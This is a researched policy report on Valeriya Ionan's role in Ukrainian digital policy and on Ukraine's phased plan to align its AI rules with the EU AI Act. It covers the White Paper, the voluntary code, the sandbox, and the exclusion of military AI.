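# Valeriya Ionan and Ukraine's plan to align its AI regulation with the EU AI Act

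## Valeriya Ionan's role and public statements on AI

Valeriya Ionan is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who served as Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation from 2019 to May 2025, with responsibility for European integration. During those years, the ministry decided to regulate artificial intelligence by giving companies voluntary tools first and passing a binding law modelled on the EU AI Act later. Ukraine wants to join the EU, which requires new members to adopt its laws. Ionan's office was therefore closely involved in the plan, although other officials presented it to the public.

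### Career and portfolio

Before joining the government, Ionan launched Quadrate 28, a company that supplied marketing, sales, HR and financial management teams on request, and co-founded MC Today, an online magazine for entrepreneurs, according to Mastercard's *Valeriya Ionan* (2023). The government set up the ministry in 2019 to deliver President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's election promise of a "state in a smartphone", and Ionan joined at the start, aged 28, as one of the youngest deputy ministers in the country, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Valeriya Ionan* (2024). The ministry's main product is Diia, an app and web portal that Ukrainians use to carry digital identity documents and access public services.

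Besides European integration, Ionan ran the national digital literacy programme, support for small businesses and the spread of digital services to the regions. By 2025 her responsibilities also included WINWIN, the national innovation strategy to 2030, according to OpenForum Europe's *Valeriya Ionan* (2025). In GovStack's *Interview with the Deputy Minister for European Integration of Ukraine* (2025), Ionan said that Diia.Education, the ministry's learning platform, had more than 2.4 million users, and that there were 14 Diia.Business advice centres in Ukraine and one in Warsaw.

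Ionan also handled the ministry's contacts with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Palantir. With colleagues from the foreign ministry, she led the Ukrainian side of the relaunch of the Tallinn Mechanism, through which partner countries support Ukraine's civilian cyber defence. The mechanism has allocated €241.7 million so far, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov appoints Valeriya Ionan as adviser on international projects*. Her most important duty for AI rules was coordinating and representing Ukraine's position in the accession negotiations on digital and media matters. This duty gets a single line in *Valeriya Ionan*, a biography from the Atlantic Council, the American think tank where she is a nonresident fellow.

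### Why an accession post bears on AI rules

EU leaders made Ukraine a candidate for membership in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. A candidate has to adopt the acquis, the body of EU law, before it joins. Negotiators work through the acquis in chapters, and Chapter 10 covers digital transformation and media. Because a candidate cannot join without adopting the AI Act, it can mostly choose only when and how to prepare. The ministry's White Paper of June 2024 therefore calls for Ukraine to adopt the EU rules gradually and to create a supervisory body for AI before accession, according to the summary in AGORA's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

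The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. The Act allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. For example, a system that a public body uses to judge who qualifies for welfare benefits needs risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things. Chatbots are subject to a lighter transparency duty, which requires that people be able to tell they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

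So the AI Act would also bind a government that wants AI to run its public services. Nearly all of Ionan's statements about AI concern public services.

### Who spoke for which part of AI policy

Mykhailo Fedorov headed the ministry from its founding until January 2026, and Oleksandr Bornyakov was one of his deputies. They were the two officials the ministry quoted when it announced its AI regulation roadmap in October 2023 and the White Paper eight months later. Heorhii Dubynskyi, another deputy minister, represented Ukraine at the international AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Ionan was responsible for European integration and partnerships, but her title alone is not enough reason to attribute the roadmap's contents to her.

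Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, made the same distinction in the 2026 edition of its international honours list, the Government AI 100. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Steps Into the Global AI Governance Club* singles out two Ukrainians on the list. Apolitical placed Bornyakov, by then acting minister, in the category for AI governance and regulation, and Ionan in the category for implementation and adoption, mainly for Diia.Business and Diia.Education. Such a list is slight evidence of what anyone did, and Digital State UA is a promotional platform that Ionan helped to create and announced in Tallinn in 2024. Still, the categories fit everything else known about the two portfolios.

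Valeriya Ionan and Valeriia Koval, whose first names are variant spellings of the same name, are different people. Koval is a later deputy minister at the same ministry, in charge of digital and offline personalised services (Delphi Economic Forum, *Valeriia Koval*, 2026), and did not take over Ionan's title.

### After May 2025

Ionan announced on Facebook in May 2025 that she was leaving her post as deputy minister. She became an adviser on innovation, digitalisation and global partnerships to Fedorov, who was then both deputy prime minister and minister. According to dev.ua's *Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation Valeria Ionan is leaving the position*, she listed her new tasks as speaking for WINWIN abroad, raising the international profile of the defence-technology cluster Brave1, helping to coordinate key areas of the ministry's work and starting new partnership projects. Her list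 did not include European integration or AI policy.

Ionan followed Fedorov to the Ministry of Defence in January 2026. On 23 January he announced that she was now "my advisor on international projects", ArmyInform reported in *Ukraine’s Minister of Defense introduces advisor on International Projects* (2026). She was one of six advisers, all unpaid, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Defense Minister Fedorov has only one advisor with any military experience*. Her job concerned foreign support, and Fedorov spoke of an audit of existing international projects and of long-term alliances with countries, funds and technology companies.

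Ionan's advisory role may not have lasted long. On 15 July 2026, Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, who had been defense minister for six months (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Two of the other advisers, Serhii Beskrestnov and Serhii Sternenko, left at once (Жоров, 2026, *Після відставки Федорова "Флеш" також заявив, що йде з посади*). Yevhenii Khmara had taken over as minister by 20 August, when Zelenskyy introduced him to the ministry's staff (President of Ukraine, 2026, *It Is Important to Have Full Mutual Understanding, Real Mutual Support*).

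It is unclear whether Ionan stayed on. The Atlantic Council lists her as a voluntary adviser to both the defence minister and the digital ministry, but its biography is undated and may be old. The bylines of two columns she published in November 2026 describe her as a technology entrepreneur and former deputy minister, with no current government role. She does not seem to have announced a departure or a renewal. The defence role probably ended in July, since Fedorov had chosen her personally and colleagues in the same position resigned with him, but nobody has confirmed this.

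In 24 Канал's *Завдання, які ШІ може робити за вас вже сьогодні* (2026), a column on delegating tasks to AI, Ionan says she runs her own businesses, including a children's brand, is writing a book, and advises governments, international organisations and technology companies.

### The "agentic state"

Most of Ionan's public statements on AI concern the idea that the state should act before the citizen asks. In a GovStack interview in February 2025, while she was still deputy minister, she said AI tools would make public services "pre-emptive" as well as reactive. By the second half of that year, she was using the term "Agentic State" for this idea. In *Diia*, an article published by Apolitical that she wrote as Fedorov's adviser, she described the ministry as laying the foundations of such a state. The term comes from AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal with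 little supervision. In the article's examples, the state registers a newborn automatically, pays benefits without paperwork, and sends out tax returns already filled in, so that citizens only need to approve them.

These examples need very different amounts of AI. A fixed rule linking two databases can trigger a payment when a birth is recorded, and such software may not count as AI under the EU law. A model that weighs a person's circumstances to decide whether the benefit is due fits the AI Act's description of a high-risk use almost word for word. Ionan writes of agents that will "tailor benefits, registrations and licences to individual needs", which could mean either, and the article does not distinguish between them.

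Ionan did not coin the phrase. Luukas Ilves, a former adviser to Fedorov on AI, and Manuel Kilian lead an initiative called The Agentic State, which published its first white paper in May 2025. *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"*, a Ukrainian news report, lists Fedorov and Ionan among the contributors to an expanded version published that October. It also reports Ilves's view that the main risk with agentic AI in government is inaction, but there is no sign that Ionan has repeated this. In 24 Канал's *Українські IT-компанії можуть створити аналог "Дії" для інших країн* (2026), a column on selling Ukrainian digital know-how abroad, she called Ilves and Kilian colleagues and friends and praised their paper for setting out the technological, organisational and managerial conditions that agentic government requires.

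Ionan calls a national large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a cornerstone of the plan. In Google's *From Crisis to Digital Power*, an interview for the company's magazine on technology and society in Europe, she said that Ukraine was training the model on Ukrainian-language data so as not to lose control of its digital future, and described AI as a "national strategic foundation". In 2026 she gave a keynote in Finland, which Digital State UA summarised in *Innovating Under Fire*. By then the model was named Siaivo, and the plan included a state "AI Factory" and Diia.AI, an agent inside the Diia app that delivers services directly. Diia.AI has since helped 3.7 million people, according to Ферчук (2026) in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, a November column on the ministry's latest 100 days.

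Ionan has also repeated the government's aim for Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries in AI by 2030, but the wording of the aim varies. The Apolitical article refers to "AI adoption and integration", and the Google interview to "AI development and implementation". Oleh Dubno's 2025 slides on the ministry's approach, published as UBA's *UkrAIne*, narrow the aim to AI in the public sector. This last version is far easier to believe. A country at war will struggle to surpass the United States or China in building AI models, but it could plausibly lead in putting AI into government services, where Diia gives it a head start. None of the three versions specifies a ranking for judging whether Ukraine has met the aim in 2030.

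Ionan's most concrete claims about AI concern user support. According to the Apolitical article, an "AI Consultant" that answers Diia users without a human operator resolved over 52% of incoming requests in the first month of its pilot. A separate "AI Assistant", which drafts replies for operators, handled 16% of the tickets assigned to them within a few weeks, or 7,993 inquiries. That implies about 50,000 such tickets, so the trial was sizeable. But the article also contains the general claim that AI "now handles more than 52% of all Diia support requests", and one month of a pilot isn't enough evidence for that. The figures also don't include how many answers were wrong, or how many people gave up and came back by another route. Those gaps are tolerable for a help desk, but the error rate would be the first thing to ask about for an agent that grants benefits.

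### How much Ionan has said about risks and rules

Direct remarks by Ionan on how Ukraine should regulate AI are hard to find in Ukrainian or English. In her main interviews and articles on AI in government, she does not discuss the AI Act, the White Paper or the voluntary code that companies signed.

Ionan's fullest statement on risk is in the Apolitical article, where she promises to keep AI "ethical, secure, and firmly centered on human needs". She adds that two documents, the Digital Agenda 2030 and a national AI strategy then in preparation, will balance "automation with inclusion, and innovation with trust". She does not say how these commitments will be met, who answers for an agent's mistake, or how a citizen could contest one. She also looks forward to agents that detect threats and launch "machine-speed responses", but does not mention human oversight, which is hard to maintain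 at that speed. She does list auditability among the benefits of AI, as a way to reduce corruption. She mentions regulation only once, when she names deregulation as one of the foundations of the WINWIN strategy.

In the GovStack interview, Ionan talked about AI in proactive services and chatbots but didn't name any standard for it. She was more specific on other subjects. She named WCAG 2.1 AA as the accessibility standard that Ukraine applies to government websites and apps, and explained how Diia's digital signature splits sensitive data between the user's phone and a secure cloud. She was the deputy minister for European integration at the time, and the AI Act had been in force for six months.

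None of GovStack's five questions to Ionan or Google's seven was about AI risk or law. GovStack is an initiative that works with Ukraine on digital infrastructure, and Google is a partner whose help Ionan praises in the interview, so neither had much reason to press her. Her other appearances are similar. The published topics of *Valeriya Ionan on Ukraine’s Digital State Vision, Diia, and Innovation During War* (2025), an episode of the Technovation podcast for technology executives, are Diia, drone production, WINWIN and the digital officers whom Ukraine placed across its ministries and regions. Because nobody asked, her silence on AI regulation is weak evidence of what she thinks about it, but better evidence that explaining AI rules was not her job.

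Ionan's views on how governments should work bear indirectly on alignment with the AI Act. In an op-ed for the GovTech Intelligence Hub, which the World Economic Forum republished in shorter form, she argued that public institutions can borrow speed and user-centred design from startups without giving up their public mission. Her example, according to the summary in Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Digital Model Gets Global Spotlight*, is Diia, which began with a handful of services and grew through user feedback. The AI Act, by contrast, requires makers of high-risk systems to complete their checks before anyone uses them. The two approaches can be reconciled, for instance by testing early versions under supervision, but Ionan has not addressed the tension in her writing on AI in government.

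Ionan's clearest writing on keeping AI under control is about her own use of it. In the first of her November 2026 columns in 24 Канал, she describes an "invisible workforce" of AI tools. Perplexity prepares her research briefings, and Claude acts as a kind of chief operating officer, setting out tasks and priorities. She keeps the vision, decisions and responsibility for herself. She also advises readers to write a "Personal AI Constitution" that records their goals, values and working rules. She recommends storing it outside any one company's product so that they can switch tools freely and choose what information to share with each.

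## The 2023 roadmap, the 2024 White Paper and the voluntary code

The ministry published its roadmap for AI regulation on 6 October 2023. It drafted the plan with its AI expert committee, whose members came from business, science and education. The plan starts with voluntary tools, followed by a binding law in the second stage. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), the ministry called this a bottom-up approach because it moves "from smaller to larger".

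In an Atlantic Council article, *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, Fedorov wrote that the first stage would last two to three years, with "no mandatory requirements or penalties". Companies would get voluntary risk assessments, a supervised environment for testing products, written recommendations and codes of conduct. Fedorov was referring to AI-specific rules. Other laws continued to apply, including the data protection law, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences.

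In June 2024 the ministry set out both stages in detail in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*. The paper proposed starting to draft the Ukrainian law as soon as the EU had adopted the AI Act. Its "possible implementation timeline" showed a draft law in 2024 and the EU's provisions being adopted gradually until 2027. In April 2026, however, a new national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law still listed the AI law as something to be developed, according to sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework*.

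Ionan seems to have had no part in presenting either document, and it was Fedorov who signed the White Paper's foreword.

### Why the ministry put the law second

Bornyakov summarized the argument in the ministry's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024): "Any drastic moves regarding innovation may slow down the development of the sector." The White Paper's fuller argument is mostly about the state's weakness. Lawmakers who wrote rules for online shopping could build on centuries of ordinary trade law. The ministry argued that AI has no such offline predecessor, so Ukraine would be starting "almost from scratch" and should let others make the first mistakes.

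An AI law also needs a regulator that can step in quickly. A system that discriminates harms more people every day until it is ordered to stop, and courts are too slow to help. But a regulator costs money and needs specialists. The ministry noted that the British government planned to spend £10 million just on strengthening its existing regulators for AI, and judged that Ukraine could not find a comparable sum during the war, even in proportion to its size. Without a regulator, the state could not track everyone who broke a strict law, so most offenders would face no action.

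The ministry's other argument was that preparing for the AI Act would help Ukrainian companies sell in Europe, whatever happened with accession. It cited a survey of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, of which 125 were headquartered abroad and 94 in Ukraine. Companies like these depend on foreign customers, and an EU firm will hesitate to build a product with a Ukrainian partner whose failure to comply could bring penalties on both.

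This is a good reason to copy the EU's rules instead of inventing different ones, but a weaker reason to delay a Ukrainian law. A company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the AI Act whether or not Ukraine has its own law, so it already has a motive to prepare. The delay matters most for companies that serve only Ukrainians, and for their users.

According to the White Paper, EU representatives told Ukraine and Moldova at a meeting in April 2024 that they could not leave AI unregulated until they joined the EU. They also said that a supervisory body had to exist by accession and that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI could not replace the EU rules. They set no dates for individual provisions, which left room for the ministry's phased plan. The meeting fell within Ionan's accession portfolio, but the White Paper does not name the attendees.

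### What the White Paper offers companies

The White Paper is not binding. The ministry describes it as "analytical material" and says it is not a policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. The ministry published a consultation version, gave the public three months to comment and promised a final version afterwards.

The White Paper has three aims, which the ministry considers equally important: keeping Ukrainian businesses competitive, protecting human rights, and joining the EU. The ministry acknowledges that the first two conflict, because more safeguards mean more obligations for companies. It says only that it has chosen a balance it can defend.

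Most of the tools depend on an assessment of how much an AI product could harm human rights. The assessor works through a set of questions and rates the product's impact as low, medium or high. For example, a system that decides who gets a job, a loan or state aid may have learned old prejudices from its training data. Instead of writing its own method, Ukraine chose to adapt HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and joined its pilot. The adaptation is scheduled for 2024 to 2026, according to the ministry's *Regulation* page.

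The rating helps decide who gets into the regulatory sandbox, where experts check a product against all the future requirements while the company is still developing it. Because places are limited, the ministry wanted products with a medium or high impact, and planned to favour startups and smaller firms. It also planned a legal advice platform for companies that did not get in. They would receive recommendations based on their assessment and carry them out themselves or with free help from law firms.

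Voluntary labelling is a much lighter tool. A developer fills in a web form about the system's training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions it can make, and receives a label for its website, though the label does not certify anything. The ministry compares this to food labelling, but the developer, unlike a food producer listing ingredients, can choose how much to disclose.

The ministry also promised written recommendations, both general and for particular fields, and has delivered many of them. It started with guidance for the media and later added guidance for universities and civil servants. In June 2025 it published recommendations for AI developers, which cover training data, the choice of a language model, human oversight, copyright and the EU's directive on liability for defective products. These give companies practical help with EU law, and companies don't have to apply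 to use them.

For the big foreign platforms, the ministry proposed a complaints channel borrowed from the EU's Digital Services Act. Ukrainian users who believed an AI service had violated their rights would complain to a "trusted flagger", a civil society organisation that filters complaints and passes the valid ones to the platform for priority treatment. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google would cover about 84% of possible human rights violations, because that was their share of the market for generative AI platforms. Market share doesn't support this estimate, because the harm depends on what people use a system for, and a small company selling facial recognition could do more damage than a popular chatbot.

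### The voluntary code

The code began as a one-page declaration of 24 September 2024, in which nine companies promised to use AI responsibly, UNN reported. They also promised to help finish a full code within three months, and they met that deadline. The *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) on the ministry's website is dated 16 December 2024 and lists 14 signatories: Grammarly, LetsData, WINSTARS.AI, YouScan.io, Valtech, Uklon, BlueBird, MacPaw, DroneUA, Gametree.me, EVE.calls, Preply, LUN and SoftServe.

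They are a varied group. Grammarly makes a writing assistant, Uklon runs a ride-hailing service, Preply connects students with tutors, and SoftServe is one of Ukraine's largest IT contractors. But the group includes no banks, hospitals, insurers or public bodies, where many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk are found.

The code has eight principles: a risk-based approach, safety and robustness, privacy and data protection, fairness, transparency, human oversight, awareness building, and respect for intellectual property. It does not cover defence or national security. Each principle sets out a general duty and lists measures that compliance "may include". The duty on human oversight is fairly strong, requiring companies to let a person review and correct an AI system's decisions and to let users challenge those that have legal or other significant consequences for them. Elsewhere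 the code is softer than the law it is supposed to prepare for. For instance, the AI Act bans social scoring, while the code lists avoiding it only as an optional example under fairness.

Two clauses weaken the code further. The companies accept its principles only as far as their internal policies, contracts and confidentiality agreements allow, so a company's own policy can override the code. In the initial phase, a company complies if it has put into practice "at least one example of the principles" and described it in its report. This could mean one example for each principle or only one altogether, in which case a single training session on cybersecurity could be enough.

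### Reporting and penalties

The signatories also agreed to support a self-regulatory organisation, which 14 companies founded by signing a memorandum on 30 June 2025. The founders were the same companies that had signed the code, with Yieldy in place of BlueBird. IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025) reports that Bornyakov again spoke for the ministry and gives his title as deputy minister for European integration, the portfolio that Ionan had left a month earlier.

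The organisation's secretariat consists of the IT Ukraine Association, which represents the industry, and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian NGO that initiated the code with the ministry and its expert committee. Under the text published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025), every signatory must report to the secretariat by 31 January on how it followed the code in the previous year. The secretariat analyses the reports and can recommend improvements, and the memorandum allows audits.

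The reporting template requires a company to cover only the principles it acted on during the year. For each one, the company names the internal documents that govern compliance and the date it last reviewed them. It can therefore report that it has a fairness policy without showing whether its system treats people fairly. Confirmation by an independent third party is optional. The code requires companies to describe any problems they had in complying, and the memorandum requires them to report violations, but the template has no section for either.

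It's also doubtful how much the public will see. The IT Ukraine Association announced that companies must report publicly every year, but under the code itself they share their reports among the signatories and separately publish material about their work, which can be just a blog post.

A company that breaks the code first gets an official warning and time to fix the problem. The secretariat can also demand corrective action and extra reports, and the company can temporarily lose some of its membership rights. There are no fines, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion, which the secretariat proposes if a company ignores its warnings or demands, or breaks the code at least twice. The other members decide by simple majority at a general meeting, after the company has had a chance to explain itself. The company can appeal to the same members within 15 days. Everyone who votes for expulsion has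 to sign the minutes, which will discourage some members from doing so in a small industry where they may be each other's clients.

The first reports were due on 31 January 2026. CEDEM's annual report for 2025, published that June, describes the organisation's founding and the duty to report but does not give the number of companies that filed. The filing date fell outside the year it covers, so the omission proves little, but the organisation does not seem to have published a count since, or announced any warnings, expulsions or new members.

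### The sandbox in numbers

The government approved the sandbox in autumn 2024, and the ministry and the Ukrainian Startup Fund opened it to AI and blockchain products in June 2025. By mid-November 2025 it had received more than 30 applications and two companies had completed the program, according to the ministry's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025). The sandbox team then had 25 people, including 11 lawyers and six experts in AI and blockchain.

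The ministry soon made it easier to apply by dropping the certificates about bankruptcy and tax debts and admitting teams that had only a concept, as it explained in *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups*. By June 2026, applications had passed 80 and all 15 companies in the first group had completed testing, the ministry reported in *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). They came from healthcare, government technology, culture and other fields, including defence, which the White Paper leaves unregulated.

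Participants get a free legal, technical and business audit, which can include a check against the AI Act and a HUDERIA assessment. The first company to finish, Artellence, gathers intelligence from open sources and has developed its own facial recognition system, according to the ministry's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025). Facial recognition is among the technologies the AI Act regulates most heavily, so at least in this case the sandbox attracted the kind of product it was meant for.

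The audit findings are confidential. The ministry reports that companies improved their products, business processes and strategies, but it does not give examples or say how many of the 15 products would count as high-risk under the AI Act. Confidentiality is reasonable for a startup that has exposed its weaknesses to outsiders, but it means nobody outside the sandbox can judge how well it prepares companies for the law. The ministry could publish anonymous totals without harming anyone.

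### Do voluntary rules prepare companies for the law?

Some signatories think the voluntary code will prepare companies for regulation. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, MacPaw's head of AI, told Ukrainska Pravda, in *Ethical implementation of AI*, that the organisation would help companies prepare for European regulation and a Ukrainian AI law. A company that has already written policies and made somebody responsible for them will have something to build on when it has to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. But the code refers companies to an OECD framework instead of asking them to sort their systems into the AI Act's risk categories, which is the first thing they will need to do when the law arrives. The sandbox checks products against the AI Act, so it is better preparation than the code, but it accepted far fewer companies than applied.

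Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who heads the software company DevRain, was more sceptical in the same article. He pointed out that the memorandum has no legal force and called its function declarative. He would prefer specific standards and clear controls, with self-assessment for low-risk products and independent certification for those that affect people's lives and safety. He also thought that following every principle would make a real project take too long and cost too much. The code can be criticised as both weak and too demanding because it lists many good practices but its test for compliance is very easy to pass.

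A more serious problem is that careless companies can stay out of the code without penalty. Krakovetsky noted that well-known companies already avoid ethical and legal violations because they fear for their reputations, while people who use AI for fraud or blackmail carry on regardless. The White Paper relies on reputation to enforce the code, so the code has the most effect on companies that already have reason to behave well. The fourteen signatories are also few, equal to about 6% of the 219 companies in the survey that the ministry cited.

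The ministry answers that a law could not catch such a company either until Ukraine has a regulator able to enforce it. This is a convincing description of 2024, but it justifies waiting only if the state uses the time to build that regulator, and progress on that is harder to see. Under the White Paper's plan, officials would learn by working on real cases in the sandbox. Participants can get feedback from the government bodies responsible for their field. However, the ministry stresses that the sandbox's experts come from the private sector, so much of the experience is going to people who may never work for a regulator.

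The preparation also started late. Companies signed the code 14 months after the roadmap came out, the sandbox opened after 20 months, and the first reports under the code were due after almost 28. By then, the two to three years Fedorov had allowed were nearly over. But the order of the stages has not changed. In September 2026 Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the ministry's WINWIN AI Centre of Excellence, repeated that the ministry would help companies adapt to the AI Act first "and only then" adopt legislation, according to IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026).

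The sandbox team must report to the Cabinet of Ministers and propose new legislation by the end of 2026. The case for having waited will be much stronger if the report shows which AI Act requirements companies struggled with and which officials can now check compliance with them.

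## Why military AI was left out of the civilian rules

The White Paper covers defence in two paragraphs under the heading "Defence Sector is Not Subject to Regulation". The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine writes there that it "in no way" intends to propose "regulation of AI systems in the defence sector". Fedorov was blunter in the foreword, writing that the sector "remains unregulated" and that Ukraine "should not limit such AI products".

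The ministry argued that if Ukraine restricted military AI on its own, it would weaken itself against Russia, which would adopt no such limits. It also argued that responsible use of military AI can be achieved "only at the level of international (humanitarian) law", through a new convention or changes to existing ones, with a way to check that states comply.

### How the exclusion compares with European law

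The EU AI Act also leaves out military AI. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private company is using them. Recital 24 explains that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. The ministry makes a similar point about international law, although the White Paper's passage on defence does not mention the EU exclusion.

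The White Paper exempts the defence sector, while the AI Act exempts military purposes. Ukraine has more than 2,000 arms manufacturers and military technology firms, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026). If one of them used AI to screen applicants for an accounting job, the White Paper's exemption would apply because the firm is in the defence sector. The AI Act's would not, because hiring an accountant is not a military purpose, and the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. A Ukrainian law that copied Article 2(3) of the Act would therefore not exempt this software, but it would exempt national security work such as intelligence, which the White Paper's passage does not mention.

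The Council of Europe's Framework Convention excludes "national defence" entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

Bornyakov signed the convention for Ukraine in Strasbourg in May 2025, and it will take effect in Ukraine once parliament ratifies it, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has signed an international convention on AI*. The convention mainly concerns how public authorities use AI, so ratification would matter for Diia but not for the army. Bornyakov also linked the convention to Diia, saying that AI would soon be part of Diia and the school app Mriia and needed a safe foundation.

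### What the armed forces use AI for

When the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine presented the roadmap in October 2023, Fedorov called the use of AI in military technology "especially important". He said it helped record the movements of Russian equipment and troops, shoot down missiles and guide drones to their targets.

Many of the companies behind such systems work with Brave1, the defence-technology cluster the government launched in April 2023. It gives developers grants and connects them with soldiers and investors. Resilience Media reported that Brave1 has registered over 300 AI-based products, of which the military uses more than 70. Brave1 also runs the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where more than 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data, partly to detect Shahed-type attack drones, according to UNN's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies granted access to combat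 data for AI training*.

In March 2026 the defence ministry opened its own AI centre, A1, under Danylo Tsvok, who had held the government's top civilian AI post. In LB.ua's interview *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Tsvok said that AI was already steering drones through the last stretch of flight, even under electronic jamming. He also listed operational planning, interceptor drones, ground robots and automated gun turrets, and said that drone swarms were still at the pilot stage.

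Humans still fly most drones, according to *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). But Tsvok wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. He told Hunder that the fighting could become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years.

The work continued after Fedorov's dismissal in July. On 18 November, Ukraine and Denmark signed a letter of intent on defence AI, and a separate agreement gave Denmark's defence AI centre access to Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training models, according to Ukrinform's *Україна і Данія співпрацюватимуть у сфері штучного інтелекту для оборони* (2026). The same month, the British-Ukrainian startup Pai Defence raised $5 million to expand its AI drone-detection system along the front line, according to Laichter's *AI to predict Russian drone flight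 paths attracts $5 million in investment* (2026).

In early December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that the 429th Achilles brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tested autonomous navigation for ground robots in combat. In the headline, Militarnyi called it the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot. But the system was for navigation, so the report is not evidence that a machine chose a target.

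### The case for leaving defence out

The main argument is urgency. Tsvok told the Associated Press that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than the enemy, and that AI was "about our survival". Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must repeat their advance checks after every substantial change. But Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Repeating the Act's checks could delay updates that soldiers need immediately.

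Consistency with EU law is another reason to exclude military AI, since a Ukrainian law that covered weapons would go beyond what accession requires. Armed forces also have their own chain of command, secrecy rules and legal duties, and a new civilian regulator would struggle to inspect a targeting system in wartime.

These are good reasons to keep the army out of a law modelled on the AI Act, but not to go without domestic rules for military AI. The EU exclusion leaves member states free to write their own, and not every rule weakens an army. For example, requiring developers to test whether a model can tell Ukrainian vehicles from Russian ones would protect Ukraine's own troops.

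Ukraine has also restricted its own use of military AI without waiting for Russia. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media. These rules are hard to reconcile with the White Paper's claim that responsible use is possible only through international law.

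### The riskiest uses and the rules that remain

The obvious objection is that the exclusion leaves out the most dangerous uses of AI. The AI Act imposes a transparency duty on makers of customer-service chatbots but no duties on makers of software that selects people for drones to attack.

International humanitarian law still applies to such software. Armed forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Ukraine is a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But these rules do not set an acceptable error rate for a recognition model or give an outside body the right to inspect it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross,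 told UNITED24 Media that there was clearly a need for clarity.

The defence ministry's rule on human verification is more specific, but it is unclear how firm it is. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rule may be an internal instruction that the ministry could change without public debate. Tsvok told LB.ua that the current approach was to keep a human in the loop, but that a turret could fire on its own if the enemy's direction was known and it was certain that no friendly forces were in the area. He was more cautious about places where civilians might be present. *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield* (D'Anieri, 2026) reports that Fedorov, while defence minister, spoke publicly of deploying fully autonomous defences at the front.

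Ukrainian forces may already have used such weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew without human oversight near Bakhmut about two years ago and hit a truck and a couple of Russian soldiers. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence of this but does not say whether the current rule was in force at the time.

Human approval may also be a weak safeguard. In the same article, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, called the idea "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This goes too far, since someone who can stop a strike will catch some mistakes, but how many depends on how long they have to decide and how free they are to overrule the system.

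The draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation provides for a working group on ethics and law, which would develop non-binding recommendations on military AI. It also includes training for commanders and operators in the ethical use of military AI. The deadline is December 2027, a year after the deadline for a special programme to fund defence AI.

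### Ukraine's position in international talks

If the White Paper is right that only international law can regulate military AI, Ukraine's diplomacy matters more here than its AI law. According to the column *The Frankenstein War*, Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that AI was part of "the most destructive arms race in human history" and called on the world to regulate AI weapons.

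That December, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and another on military AI more broadly by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that opposed or abstained, and Ukraine is not among them. Ukraine voted on outer space at the same meeting, so it probably voted for both resolutions.

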